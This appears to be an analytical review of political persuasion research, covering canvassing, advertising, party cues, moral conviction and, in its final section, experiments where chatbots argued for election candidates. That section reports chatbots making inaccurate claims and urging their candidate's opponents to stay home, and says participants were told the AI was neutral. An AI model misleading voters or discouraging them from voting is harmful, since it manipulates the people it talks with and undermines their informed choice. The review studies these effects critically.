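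Effects in the older studies of primaries vary widely. Automated calls moved support by 0.4 points, while a candidate for county commissioner who knocked on doors herself gained 42 points, with an interval from 5 to 80. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clearly significant, but the interval around their average includes zero. A mailing provides more precise evidence, having moved support by 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.2. Campaign contact can therefore work in primaries, but it is unclear whether its typical effect is one point or ten.

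The case is stronger for ballot measures. Twelve of the 23 estimates come from one voting guide mailed to people in Oregon. It moved support by 1.6 to 2.8 points on each of the ten measures that had organised opposition, and hardly at all on the two that didn't. Those twelve results are more like one study than twelve, but other campaigns also moved support. A 2011 canvass on collective bargaining rights moved it by 6.5 points, and phone calls and visits about a proposal to define a fetus as a person moved it by 6.3.

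### What a party label might explain

Kalla and Broockman attribute the contrast mainly to party labels. Suppose a canvasser visits a Democrat who wants a higher minimum wage shortly before a general election, and explains that the Democratic candidate would raise it and the Republican wouldn't. The voter may not have known this, but it gives them no reason to switch, because they would already choose the Democrat based on the party label. Labels don't help the voter choose in a primary, where every candidate has the same one, or on most ballot measures, which have none. In a primary, learning which of four Democrats has the best record on wages could decide their vote.

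The argument depends on voters' opinions matching their party's positions. A Republican who supports abortion rights might abandon a Republican senator over the issue, as some in Oregon may have done. Kalla and Broockman point out that such *cross-pressured* voters, whose opinions conflict with their party loyalty, have become rarer. As a result, accurate information about a candidate increasingly gives people another reason to vote as they already planned to.

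Comparing general elections with primaries can't establish this, because the contests also differ in how familiar the choices are and how much news coverage they get. Two of Working America's 2016 canvasses allow closer comparisons, because the same canvassers talked to the same voters about several races.

In North Carolina, researchers left leaflets about the governor's race, in which candidates had party labels, and about a state Supreme Court race, in which they didn't. Support rose by about 3.5 points for the candidate for governor and 9 points for the court candidate. Only the court result was statistically significant, as the theory predicts. But the gap between the two effects is within the margin of error, and some people may have had the leaflets in front of them when they answered. Judges are also less familiar to voters than governors, which could explain a larger effect in the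 court race.

In Ohio that August, canvassers discussed the Senate and presidential races in one conversation. Support for the Democrat rose by 5.9 points in the Senate race and by about half a point in the presidential race. Both races had party labels, so a more likely reason for the difference is that voters knew less about the Senate candidates than about Clinton and Trump. A missing party label may therefore matter partly because it leaves voters with less information. The results on collective bargaining and fetal personhood are also hard to explain by party cues alone, because campaigns moved those votes more than most even though the parties' positions on unions and abortion are well known.

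### Adverts tested in surveys

Broockman and Kalla examined familiarity using 291 messages about the 2020 presidential candidates. Information about Joe Biden had more effect than information about Trump. Party labels and polarisation can't explain this, because the labels were equally clear for both men and the race was equally polarised whichever candidate a message described. The most obvious remaining difference is that voters already knew more about Trump, but he also aroused unusually strong feelings, and an experiment on two candidates can't separate how much people know from how much they care. The result does show that voters in a polarised general election are more open to some campaign messages than to others.

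In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested professional adverts during the 2016 presidential campaign. In 29 weeks between March and election day, they randomly assigned members of a national sample to watch campaign adverts or a placebo advert for car insurance. The 59 experiments covered 49 adverts and 34,000 people. The adverts moved favourability towards a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to just over one point on a 0–100 scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

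Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect concealed adverts that worked very well in some circumstances. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded to similar degrees. Individual results varied a good deal, but not much more than chance would produce in samples of one or two thousand people. If journals had published only the significant results on favourability, readers would have seen one large success, one large failure and two other failures, and might have invented theories to explain the difference.

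In these experiments, adverts from the general election moved favourability slightly more than adverts from the primaries, the reverse of the pattern in field experiments. The difference was within the margin of error, and the comparison is a poor test of persuasion in a primary. Coppock and colleagues showed the adverts to people of every party and always asked how they would vote in the general election. Even people who saw an advert during the primaries could therefore use party labels to choose.

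For a comparison between types of race, the best source is a large archive of tests that campaigns ordered for their own use. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments by Swayable, a company that tests adverts online, mostly for Democratic campaigns. About half a million people watched one of 617 campaign adverts or a public service video on a subject such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes every relevant test, whatever the result, so publication bias can't distort it. The figures below are in points on a 0–100 scale:

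| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Interval | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 |

Adverts had the least effect in the race voters knew best, which again suggests that familiarity matters. However, the difference between the two 2020 rows is modest, and their intervals overlap. The gap is slightly clearer for effects on favourability, at 1.4 points against 1.0.

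The drop from 2.3 in 2018 to 1.2 in 2020 is larger but harder to trust. Some of the 2018 surveys let people answer "no opinion", and people who had seen only the placebo chose it more often, probably because they didn't know the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues left those answers out, which may have biased the 2018 average. The 2018 tests also included some primaries. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that Americans became harder to persuade in two years.

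Survey experiments can show that an advert can move people who watch it, but they are a poor guide to its effect on television, where viewers leave the room and have days or weeks to forget what they saw. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that campaign experiments probably overstate effects because they isolate a message from the noise of real politics or take place before partisan loyalties are fully active. When Hewitt and colleagues simulated real campaigns, they assumed far smaller effects than they had measured. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects some figures in their article, an effect in the field is roughly a hundredth of the corresponding effect in a survey. A 0.8-point effect in a survey is therefore compatible with an effect near zero in a field experiment.

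### Rival campaigns and poor messages

Voters could still be more persuadable than these averages suggest, because each experiment measures the effect of one more contact or advert on top of everything both campaigns have already done. Randomising individuals stops rival campaigns from cancelling out the measured effects, but it doesn't rule out saturation.

Kalla and Broockman reply that contact does work in hard-fought primaries and ballot campaigns, where voters also hear a lot from both sides. They add that few voters in their 2016 studies had received other persuasive visits. In a survey on election day, 93% of people remembered seeing campaign adverts on television, but only 26% remembered any contact in person. But memory is weak evidence here, because only 38% of the 718 respondents whom Working America had canvassed recalled a visit from any campaign. Many others could have forgotten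 visits too, and a conversation that most people forget is a fairly small dose of persuasion. Coppock and colleagues offer stronger evidence against saturation by adverts. They found similar effects in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, and elsewhere.

Small effects could also accumulate. An effect of 0.3 points per contact is well within the interval for general elections, and ten such contacts would add up to three points if none of the effects faded or overlapped. Testing this would require randomising a whole campaign rather than a single message, which researchers have only partly attempted. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an $8.9 million online advertising programme that ran for eight months against Trump in 2020. The programme did not change average turnout, but turnout doesn't show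 whether anyone switched candidates. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) did measure votes, by randomising Democratic adverts on Facebook and Instagram by ZIP code in Florida's 2018 elections and comparing the official results. People saw the adverts more than 1.1 million times, and the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was very small.

Shifts in opinion may also cancel out, with some voters moving towards a candidate and others moving away, as Black and white voters seem to have done in North Carolina. This doesn't appear to be common. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent tendency for canvassing to push partisans back towards their own party, or to persuade independents. Their tests of these subgroups are imprecise, especially for independents, so they can rule out large opposing effects more confidently than small ones.

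Poor messages are a more serious possibility. Working America had succeeded in Philadelphia, and its 2016 canvass to raise turnout in North Carolina added nearly two percentage points, 43% more than such canvasses usually achieve. But an organisation can be good at visiting voters and still have little to say that would change their minds about a presidential nominee. The Oregon mailing worked because it told people something relevant that they didn't know.

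The advert archive suggests that an advert two standard deviations above average would move vote choice by about 1.5 points in the 2020 presidential race, against 0.8 for a typical one. That difference could matter a lot to a campaign that shows the advert to millions of people. Such adverts are hard to produce by following rules, because Hewitt and colleagues found that almost no feature of an advert, such as its tone, messenger or use of facts, consistently predicted success from one set of elections to the next. Even an advert this good would have had less effect on the presidential race than an average one had in the 2018 tests, so bad scripts alone are unlikely to explain the small effects. However, the archive contains only videos that campaigns chose to make, and a video can't answer a viewer's objections.

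## Experiments on policy opinions: party cues, moral conviction and strongly held views

Kalla and Broockman attribute the weak effects of general-election campaigns mainly to party labels. If labels stop people from responding to arguments, arguments about a policy should also fail once people learn their party's position on it. This is hard to test in campaigns because canvassers can't hide a candidate's party. In a survey experiment, researchers can tell only some people their party's position, then give them an argument against it.

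### Party cues and arguments

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) studied opinions on offshore oil drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Participants read arguments for and against, some strong and some weak. One group was told nothing about the parties. Another was told which side each party favoured, but that the parties were not far apart and each had members on both sides. A third was told that the parties were far apart and that each was united.

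When the parties seemed close together, or nobody mentioned them, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, partisans followed their own party even if its argument was weaker. They also felt more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and asked each person about five of 24 policies. Before each answer, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. Rand and Tappin give an example in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Trump voters read a message that cited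 a 2014 Senate report and argued that waterboarding and similar techniques rarely produce reliable intelligence. Some also learned that Trump had endorsed the techniques.

The leaders' positions moved opinion, often by more than the messages did. But the messages worked about equally well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under several further checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show whether repeating the experiment with new participants would give the same results.

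A party cue can change people's final opinion of a policy without changing how much an argument moves that opinion. Suppose people rate a proposed road toll from 0 to 100, and some of them read an argument for it.

| What people know about their leader | Rating without the argument | Rating with the argument | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| The leader opposes the toll, and people still weigh the argument | 38 | 44 | 6 |
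| The leader opposes the toll, and people dismiss the argument | 38 | 39 | 1 |

In the second row, the cue lowers support by 12 points and the argument raises it by six, so people who receive both end up at 44, on their leader's side of the scale. The argument has its full effect, but someone who looked only at the final rating would conclude that party loyalty had overridden it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results resemble the second row.

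This explains how partisans can side with their party against a better argument and still be persuadable. It doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Druckman and colleagues also found that polarisation reduced the effect of the arguments themselves (third row). The results may differ partly because their participants read arguments on both sides, so a partisan could accept the party's own argument, however weak, and use it against the other one. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's participants read a message on one side only and had to think of any objections themselves.

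The newer experiment is the better guide to whether a cue blocks an argument, because it covers 24 policies instead of two. *Exposure to Arguments and Evidence Changes Partisan Attitudes*, the preprint, notes that the result was the same when people learned both leaders' positions, which is closer to a polarised debate. Some participants must already have known what Trump or Biden thought, so there was some party influence even in the group without a cue. But many others evidently learned something from the cues, since the cues changed their answers. A more serious limitation is that participants saw the leader's position without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply, as the researchers acknowledged in a press release from MIT Sloan (2023). In ordinary politics, a party also gives its supporters counterarguments.

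Party cues are especially useful to people who know little else about a policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about the policy. Urging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. They seem to have followed their party partly because they lacked information, which thinking harder didn't provide.

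Parties as well as arguments can therefore influence opinions on an obscure policy. One example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the experiment reported in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, support was about four points higher on a 100-point scale when the information came from someone in the participant's own party rather than the other party. Trust in the messenger differed by 10 to 13 points, so most of the distrust did not carry over to the policy. Compared with a neutral messenger, the effect could be only half as large.

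The leader's identity may matter most when the leader says something unexpected. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, had people listen to speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Trump, or to an actor reading the same words. The president's own voice added to the effect of the words only when he took an unexpected position and the listener belonged to his party. This fits the Bayesian account, which predicts that supporters learn little from hearing their leader repeat a position they already know.

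A polarised context can also change opinions without giving people any new information. In an experiment with 12,960 Americans, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (*Us vs Them*, 2026) found that making an economic or cultural conflict more salient increased disagreement on a range of political issues by 8% to 35%. They think that people move towards a stereotype of whichever group the conflict brings to mind, and away from groups that no longer seem relevant. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as a worker in a debate about wages might think of themselves as a churchgoer in a debate about schools, and give more conservative answers.

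### Persuasion in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock found that the same argument moved supporters and opponents of a policy in the same direction and by similar amounts. If partisans judged arguments mainly by whether they suit their side, Democrats and Republicans should move by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. In one set of experiments, which Coppock ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, people read newspaper opinion pieces making a libertarian case on subjects such as a flat income tax. Both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the writers' views.

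When an argument shifts both parties' opinions by the same amount, the gap between them does not change. For example, if an argument for a higher minimum wage raises support from 75 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 35 to 40 percent among Republicans, the gap is still 40 points. A persistent gap is therefore not evidence that either party ignored the argument.

An older, influential experiment seemed to show the reverse. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, and both supporters and opponents reported that their convictions had grown stronger. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) recounts that critics objected to relying on students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. When other researchers measured attitudes directly, they failed to find the polarisation. People who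 have just criticised a study may feel more certain even if their attitudes have not changed.

Coppock's experiments excluded cues about where groups stood. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment extends the finding to people who receive such cues.

An endorsement of a vaccine mainly shows who supports it, and can divide people even when information about the vaccine doesn't. *Endorsements vs. information* reports a series of experiments designed with health authorities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsers often lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump polarised responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised those intentions and rarely polarised responses, even though the virus had become a party issue in an election year.

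### Choosing messages for basic income and immigration

Even when average responses are similar, some people may respond better to one message than another. Campaigns try to exploit such differences through *microtargeting*, using personal data to decide who sees which message. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, measured how much this helps. They made adverts about universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and used the results of a first phase to predict which advert would work best on which kind of person. That phase had more than 23,000 participants, according to MIT News. They then tested three strategies on new participants, showing them the advert predicted to work best for them, the advert with the best average result, or one picked at random.

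Targeting outperformed the other strategies by 70% or more on average, but most of the advantage came from the immigration bill. Opinions on the bill moved clearly only when people saw an advert chosen for them, whereas opinions on basic income moved under every strategy. Matching adverts to more than one personal characteristic did not make them more persuasive.

This fits the idea that almost any reasonable case can move opinion on an unfamiliar policy, while moving opinion on a familiar one takes an argument people haven't already discounted. But two policies are too few to establish this, and the immigration adverts may simply have been worse on average.

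Experiments with machine-written messages also show that untargeted arguments can work on immigration. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which included immigration among its topics, nearly every kind of AI message moved attitudes against participants' initial positions, by 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale. A generic message did about as well as one customised for the reader. The only approach that failed was motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the AI draws out people's own reasons for change. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* likewise found no advantage in giving OpenAI's GPT-4 model the reader's politics and demographic details. Targeting did help in Tappin and colleagues' study, perhaps because they chose among adverts they had already tested on similar people, whereas these two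 studies relied on a model to predict what would appeal to each reader.

### Moral conviction

Party loyalty can make people resist an argument about a policy, and Linda Skitka argues that moral conviction can too. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), she, Nicholas Aramovich and Brad Lytle tested resistance to group pressure by confronting participants with a majority that supported the use of torture. People who saw their opposition to torture more strongly as a matter of right and wrong conformed less, both in front of the group and in private.

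The researchers measured moral conviction rather than assigned it, so its relationship with resistance is a correlation. People with strong moral convictions about torture may also have thought about it more, or have friends who agree with them, and researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them. The study also tested responses to other people's opinions, which are a weak reason to change one's mind about torture, so someone could ignore a majority and still respond to good evidence.

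To find out whether moral conviction itself causes resistance to persuasion, researchers have to vary it randomly across participants. Andrew Luttrell and colleagues came close to this in *Making It Moral* (2016). They led some participants to see an attitude they already held as based on morality, and others to see it as based on something else. In two of the three experiments, participants then read a message against their view, and those led to see their view as moral changed their minds less. Other indicators of attitude strength did not explain the difference.

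Because Luttrell and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the result is evidence that a lack of new information is not the only reason people resist. But a label received a few minutes earlier is very different from a lifelong belief that abortion is murder. Some participants may also have resisted to live up to a flattering description of themselves. The experiment shows that seeing an attitude as moral can add some resistance, but it doesn't measure how much a real moral conviction causes.

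The type of argument matters too. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, published in 2019, Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty measured how far people based an attitude on morality, then gave them either a moral or a practical argument against it. The moral argument worked better on people whose attitudes had a strong moral basis, and the practical one worked better on everyone else. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty on principle might be more open to an argument about justice for victims than to one about costs. The researchers assigned the arguments at random but not the moral basis of people's attitudes, so the difference in response could come from something else that goes with a moral attitude, such as caring more about the issue.

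Moral arguments may make people harder to persuade later. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans. Participants read a moral argument, a non-moral argument or a control text about new software for crime surveillance and for hiring. Both arguments turned people against the software. The moral argument also made them less willing to compromise and more likely to see the subject as a moral issue, while the non-moral argument made them less likely to see it as one.

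Because these experiments assigned arguments at random, they are stronger evidence than a correlation that the arguments changed people's moral conviction. Together with Luttrell's labelling experiments, they suggest that a campaign that wins people over with a moral argument may also make them more resistant to the other side's reply. The hiring software experiments did not test this by presenting such a reply. Few people had firm views on hiring software beforehand, so the results are better evidence of how moral convictions form than of how to change existing ones.

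### Arguments against a person's most important view

Most persuasion experiments give everyone the same issue, and many participants don't care much about it. Defenders of motivated reasoning can therefore object that the researchers picked the wrong issue. To answer this objection, Velez and Liu asked participants to name a political issue they cared about deeply and say where they stood on it. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, turned each answer into a one-sentence statement and wrote arguments about it. No single issue accounted for more than a quarter of the answers, so an experiment on abortion or healthcare alone would have missed most participants' main concern.

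Participants held these views firmly. In one experiment, they rated their certainty about their chosen issue at 96 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for an issue they followed without strong opinions. About three-quarters had held their view on the chosen issue for more than four years.

In the first two experiments, people read four short, fairly neutral arguments and wrote down their thoughts about each. Some read only arguments for their position, some only arguments against, and some two of each. They reacted much as Taber and Lodge's students had. In the first experiment, people dismissed or belittled about 25% of opposing arguments, compared with 9% of supporting ones. Yet agreement with the position hardly changed, and certainty fell slightly in some of the groups that had read opposing arguments, so people can evidently dispute an argument without becoming more extreme.

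The remaining three experiments compared whole paragraphs with an unrelated text. In the third experiment, a later version, GPT-3.5, wrote a passionate but civil rebuttal. In the fourth, it wrote an emotional attack, which told one supporter of free public college that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". The fifth tested both styles.

| Experiment and argument | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
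| Third, civil | Agreement with own position (1–7) | −0.51 |
| Third, civil | Certainty (1–9) | About zero |
| Fourth, hostile | Willingness to defend the position in public | +0.19 |
| Fourth, hostile | Willingness to bear costs for it | +0.18 |
| Fifth, civil | Willingness to defend the position in public | −0.22 |
| Fifth, civil | Willingness to bear costs for it | +0.09, not significant |
| Fifth, hostile | Willingness to defend the position in public | −0.02, not significant |
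| Fifth, hostile | Willingness to bear costs for it | +0.20 |

The drop in agreement in the third experiment is equivalent to 8.5 points on a 0–100 scale, or 0.26 standard deviations. That is a substantial effect on an opinion people had chosen as one of their most important, and it was larger among those who knew more about politics. Velez and Liu didn't give the same paragraphs to people who cared less about the issue, so their experiment shows that people can be persuaded on issues that are important to them, but not whether importance makes them harder to persuade.

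Some of the positions were also easy to soften. One participant's core view was that Congress should address healthcare costs, and one argument against it was that no single solution fits everyone. Agreeing a little less with such a broad statement is a smaller concession than changing sides on abortion.

Velez and Liu changed the outcome measures after the third experiment because most people had started at the top of the earlier scales, a ceiling effect that made hardening difficult to detect. The new scales measured how willing people were to act for their position, such as by defending it in a public interview or giving something up for it. These scales left room for an increase, but they measure commitment, and someone can become more willing to argue for free college without wanting more of it.

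The evidence that hostility hardens people is suggestive but inconsistent. The attack increased both measures of commitment in the fourth experiment but only one in the fifth. If the groups in the fifth experiment were about the same size, the difference between the two styles was just outside the margin of error for willingness to defend the position (0.20) but within it for willingness to bear costs (0.11). *The Fairest Test*, a later essay by one of the researchers, calls the hardening "an interesting corner case".

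*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) tested the role of hostility more directly, in two experiments about the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, with 6,020 people. Both experiments focused on healthcare costs, which Democrats and Republicans had rated as equally important, so different priorities were unlikely to explain any difference in their reactions. Without provocation, both groups' views moved in the same direction, whether the evidence was strong or weak. Over the following surveys, they forgot unwelcome information no faster than welcome information.

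Kim also made some partisans feel hostile towards the other party before they read the information, and added derogatory remarks to some of the messages. Either change made people less receptive to unwelcome information and more receptive to welcome information, which moved the parties further apart. Because Kim assigned the hostility at random, differences in what people already knew or valued can't explain the result. This is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than Taber and Lodge had, and it shows that people's responses depend as much on how they encounter an argument as on the policy it concerns. A calm message about a bitterly disputed law can therefore be more persuasive than an insulting message about a less divisive one.

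## Experiments with AI conversations about candidates

Unlike a leaflet or an advert, a chatbot can find facts on whatever subject a voter cares about and reply to objections. If campaigns fail in general elections mainly because their messages are poor, chatbots should do much better. If voters already know enough about the candidates, or are too committed to change their minds, even a good conversation should have little effect. Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in three national elections and found a small effect in the United States and much larger ones in Canada and Poland.

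### How the conversations worked

In late August and early September 2024, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans (1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents) through the online survey platforms Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Participants first placed themselves on a scale between Harris and Trump and rated how likely they were to vote. A random half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to their vote from a list of 19. The other half chose a personal quality, such as integrity or competence, also from a list of 19. Everyone wrote a few sentences on why the issue or quality mattered and how the candidates differed on it.

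Participants then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump. The chatbot received the participant's earlier answers and could search the internet for recent information. It was instructed to be respectful and fact-based, and to begin by acknowledging the participant's views. Afterwards, participants answered the questions about preference and voting again.

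Lin and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study was about how people and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. They disclosed its persuasive purpose at the end. Nature Asia (2025) says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match what they were first told.

The other two experiments took place in spring 2025. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one that favoured either Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or his conservative opponent, Karol Nawrocki. These conversations were all about policy. Some participants got a restricted chatbot, which let Lin and colleagues test what made the standard one persuasive. Of the participants, 766 Canadians and 523 Poles talked with the standard version.

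None of the three experiments had a neutral conversation as a control, so only two-sided contrasts compare randomly assigned groups.

### What the headline numbers compare

The table gives those two-sided contrasts, with 95% confidence intervals for preference. For Canada and Poland, it covers only the standard chatbot. The last two rows come from a question about how people would vote if the election (in Poland, the first round) were held that day.

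| Difference between the two chatbots | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, 0–100 scale | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Share choosing Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | 3.1 percentage points | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Share choosing Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki | 2.2 percentage points | 9.8 | 6.3 |

The shift towards each candidate was about half as large as these contrasts. In Canada, average preference moved 4.6 points towards Carney after a conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after one with the pro-Poilievre chatbot. In Poland, each chatbot moved people by 5.2 points. If the two American chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points.

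In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the article, Lin and colleagues give the referees a second figure of roughly ten percentage points, for how much the Canadian and Polish chatbots changed vote choice among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate. This figure is close to the contrast in preference, but it measures something different, the change over time in the share of that subgroup who would vote a certain way.

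Press accounts tend to mix different measures of the effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the main result as voters moving towards the candidate they liked less, which fits the subgroup figures but not the contrasts for the whole sample. Vargiu and Nai, who were among the paper's referees, write that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points, but the average one-way effect was about half that.

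The distinction matters when comparing chatbots with adverts, whose effects are normally one-sided. A one-way shift of 1.4 points is only modestly larger than the 0.8 points by which a typical advert moved vote choice in the 2020 presidential race. David Rand, a senior author of the research, says in Scientific American that the findings go against the prevailing belief that political views are extremely hard to change. The Canadian and Polish results do challenge that belief, but the American result is much closer to what researchers already knew. Lin and colleagues concede in their replies that it was not much larger than the effect of traditional adverts.

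One referee objected that a shift from 100 to 98 on the preference scale may have no practical meaning. Vargiu and Nai objected that the scale forces people to weigh one candidate against the other, so an answer of 50 could come from someone who likes both, dislikes both or doesn't care. Lin and colleagues responded to both objections by pointing to the vote-choice question, which also let people choose another candidate or say they wouldn't vote. The chatbots changed those answers in all three countries, so the effects were not limited to small shifts among committed supporters.

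These are still survey answers. Lin and colleagues told participants about the persuasion before the election to avoid influencing real votes, so they could not test whether anyone voted differently.

### Policy, personality and facts

In the United States, conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality. The published regression implies a contrast of 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality. A chatbot discussing policy can tell a voter what a candidate has done or promised, whereas one discussing trustworthiness mostly offers a judgement, which the voter can easily reject.

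The difference is less certain than the overall effect. If the subject of the conversation made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3.5% of the time. When Lin and colleagues left out 65 people who had failed an attention check, that figure rose to 6.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold, and the estimated gap fell from 1.9 to 1.6 points. The main effects remained clearly significant when they adjusted for the paper's many comparisons at a referee's request.

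The experiments in Canada and Poland provide stronger evidence about facts, because Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that was not allowed to use them:

| Version of the chatbot | Contrast in Canada | Contrast in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Not allowed to use facts or evidence | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Not allowed to tailor its arguments to the person | Not tested | 8.4 |
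| Given no advice on how to persuade | Not tested | 8.1 |

Removing facts cut the effect by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Chatbots without facts still offered some argument. One compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a gardener tending the economy. Removing tailoring cut the effect by 1.6 points, which left it still large and was well within the margin of error. But that margin is wide enough that tailoring could have added several points.

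A referee complained that the instructions for the fact-free version of the chatbot were confusing and close to "lobotomizing", because they also banned critical thinking and any other strategy based on reason. Lin and colleagues replied that the model still wrote coherent messages, and published examples. But their own analysis shows that this version also anticipated fewer objections and asked fewer thought-provoking questions. The experiment therefore shows that removing facts and reasoning together makes a chatbot much less persuasive, but not how much of the loss is due to each.

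A chatbot's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Lin and colleagues used another AI model to check the chatbots' claims, and found that claims made for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. For example, the pro-Trump chatbot credited him with economic growth that had largely begun under Barack Obama. The pro-Harris chatbot also made errors, such as presenting climate plans from her earlier presidential campaign as current policy. The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive than the others. But Lin and colleagues didn't randomly assign accuracy, so their results don't show whether a deliberately dishonest chatbot would be more or less persuasive.

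Lin and colleagues argue that their results contradict theories of motivated reasoning, which they say predict that people will ignore unwelcome facts. The results do contradict that strong version, because people who opposed a candidate moved towards that candidate after hearing evidence, and moved less when the chatbot offered none. A weaker version, in which people discount unwelcome evidence without ignoring it, is harder to rule out. It predicts smaller shifts where people feel more strongly about the candidates, which is consistent with the American result.

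### Opponents and supporters

In all three countries, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further than people who already supported that candidate. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect. Lin and colleagues told the referees that most supporters in the American experiment started at or very near the end of the scale.

Regression to the mean may also exaggerate the difference. A drift away from an extreme first answer looks like persuasion among opponents of the chatbot's candidate, but like resistance or even backlash among supporters. In Poland, for example, Nawrocki's supporters became 3.3 points less favourable to him after talking with the fact-free chatbot promoting him. Lin and colleagues attribute the shift to the chatbot, but without a neutral control group it could equally be regression to the mean.

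Comparing similar voters across the two chatbots avoids the problem, because the drift should be the same in both groups. In the American regression, the difference between the chatbots is about 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and 2.1 points for someone equally far to the Harris side. Strong Trump supporters had little room to move further towards him, so most of the 3.7 points must have come from the pro-Harris chatbot. Opposition to a candidate therefore didn't stop people from moving towards that candidate, even in the most polarised of the three races.

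The effects on turnout were less consistent. The American chatbots encouraged people to vote if they already supported the chatbot's candidate, and gave opponents reasons to stay at home, such as that a single vote won't decide the election. Stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and by 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump one. Opponents' stated likelihood of voting did not fall.

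In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues dropped the discouragement but kept the encouragement. The next table compares supporters who heard the case for their own candidate with those who heard the case for the rival.

| Supporters of | Difference in stated likelihood of voting | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Carney | 0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Poilievre | 1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
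| Trzaskowski | 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Nawrocki | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

Outside the United States, only Trzaskowski's supporters showed a clear gain, and it almost disappeared with each of the other three versions of the Polish chatbot. Those versions also encouraged his supporters to vote, so the gain may well be due to chance.

### What was left after a month

Americans who returned for the second survey took it an average of 41 days after the conversation. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in preference remained (interval 23% to 44%). The estimate falls to a quarter if everyone who didn't return is assumed to have gone back to their original view.

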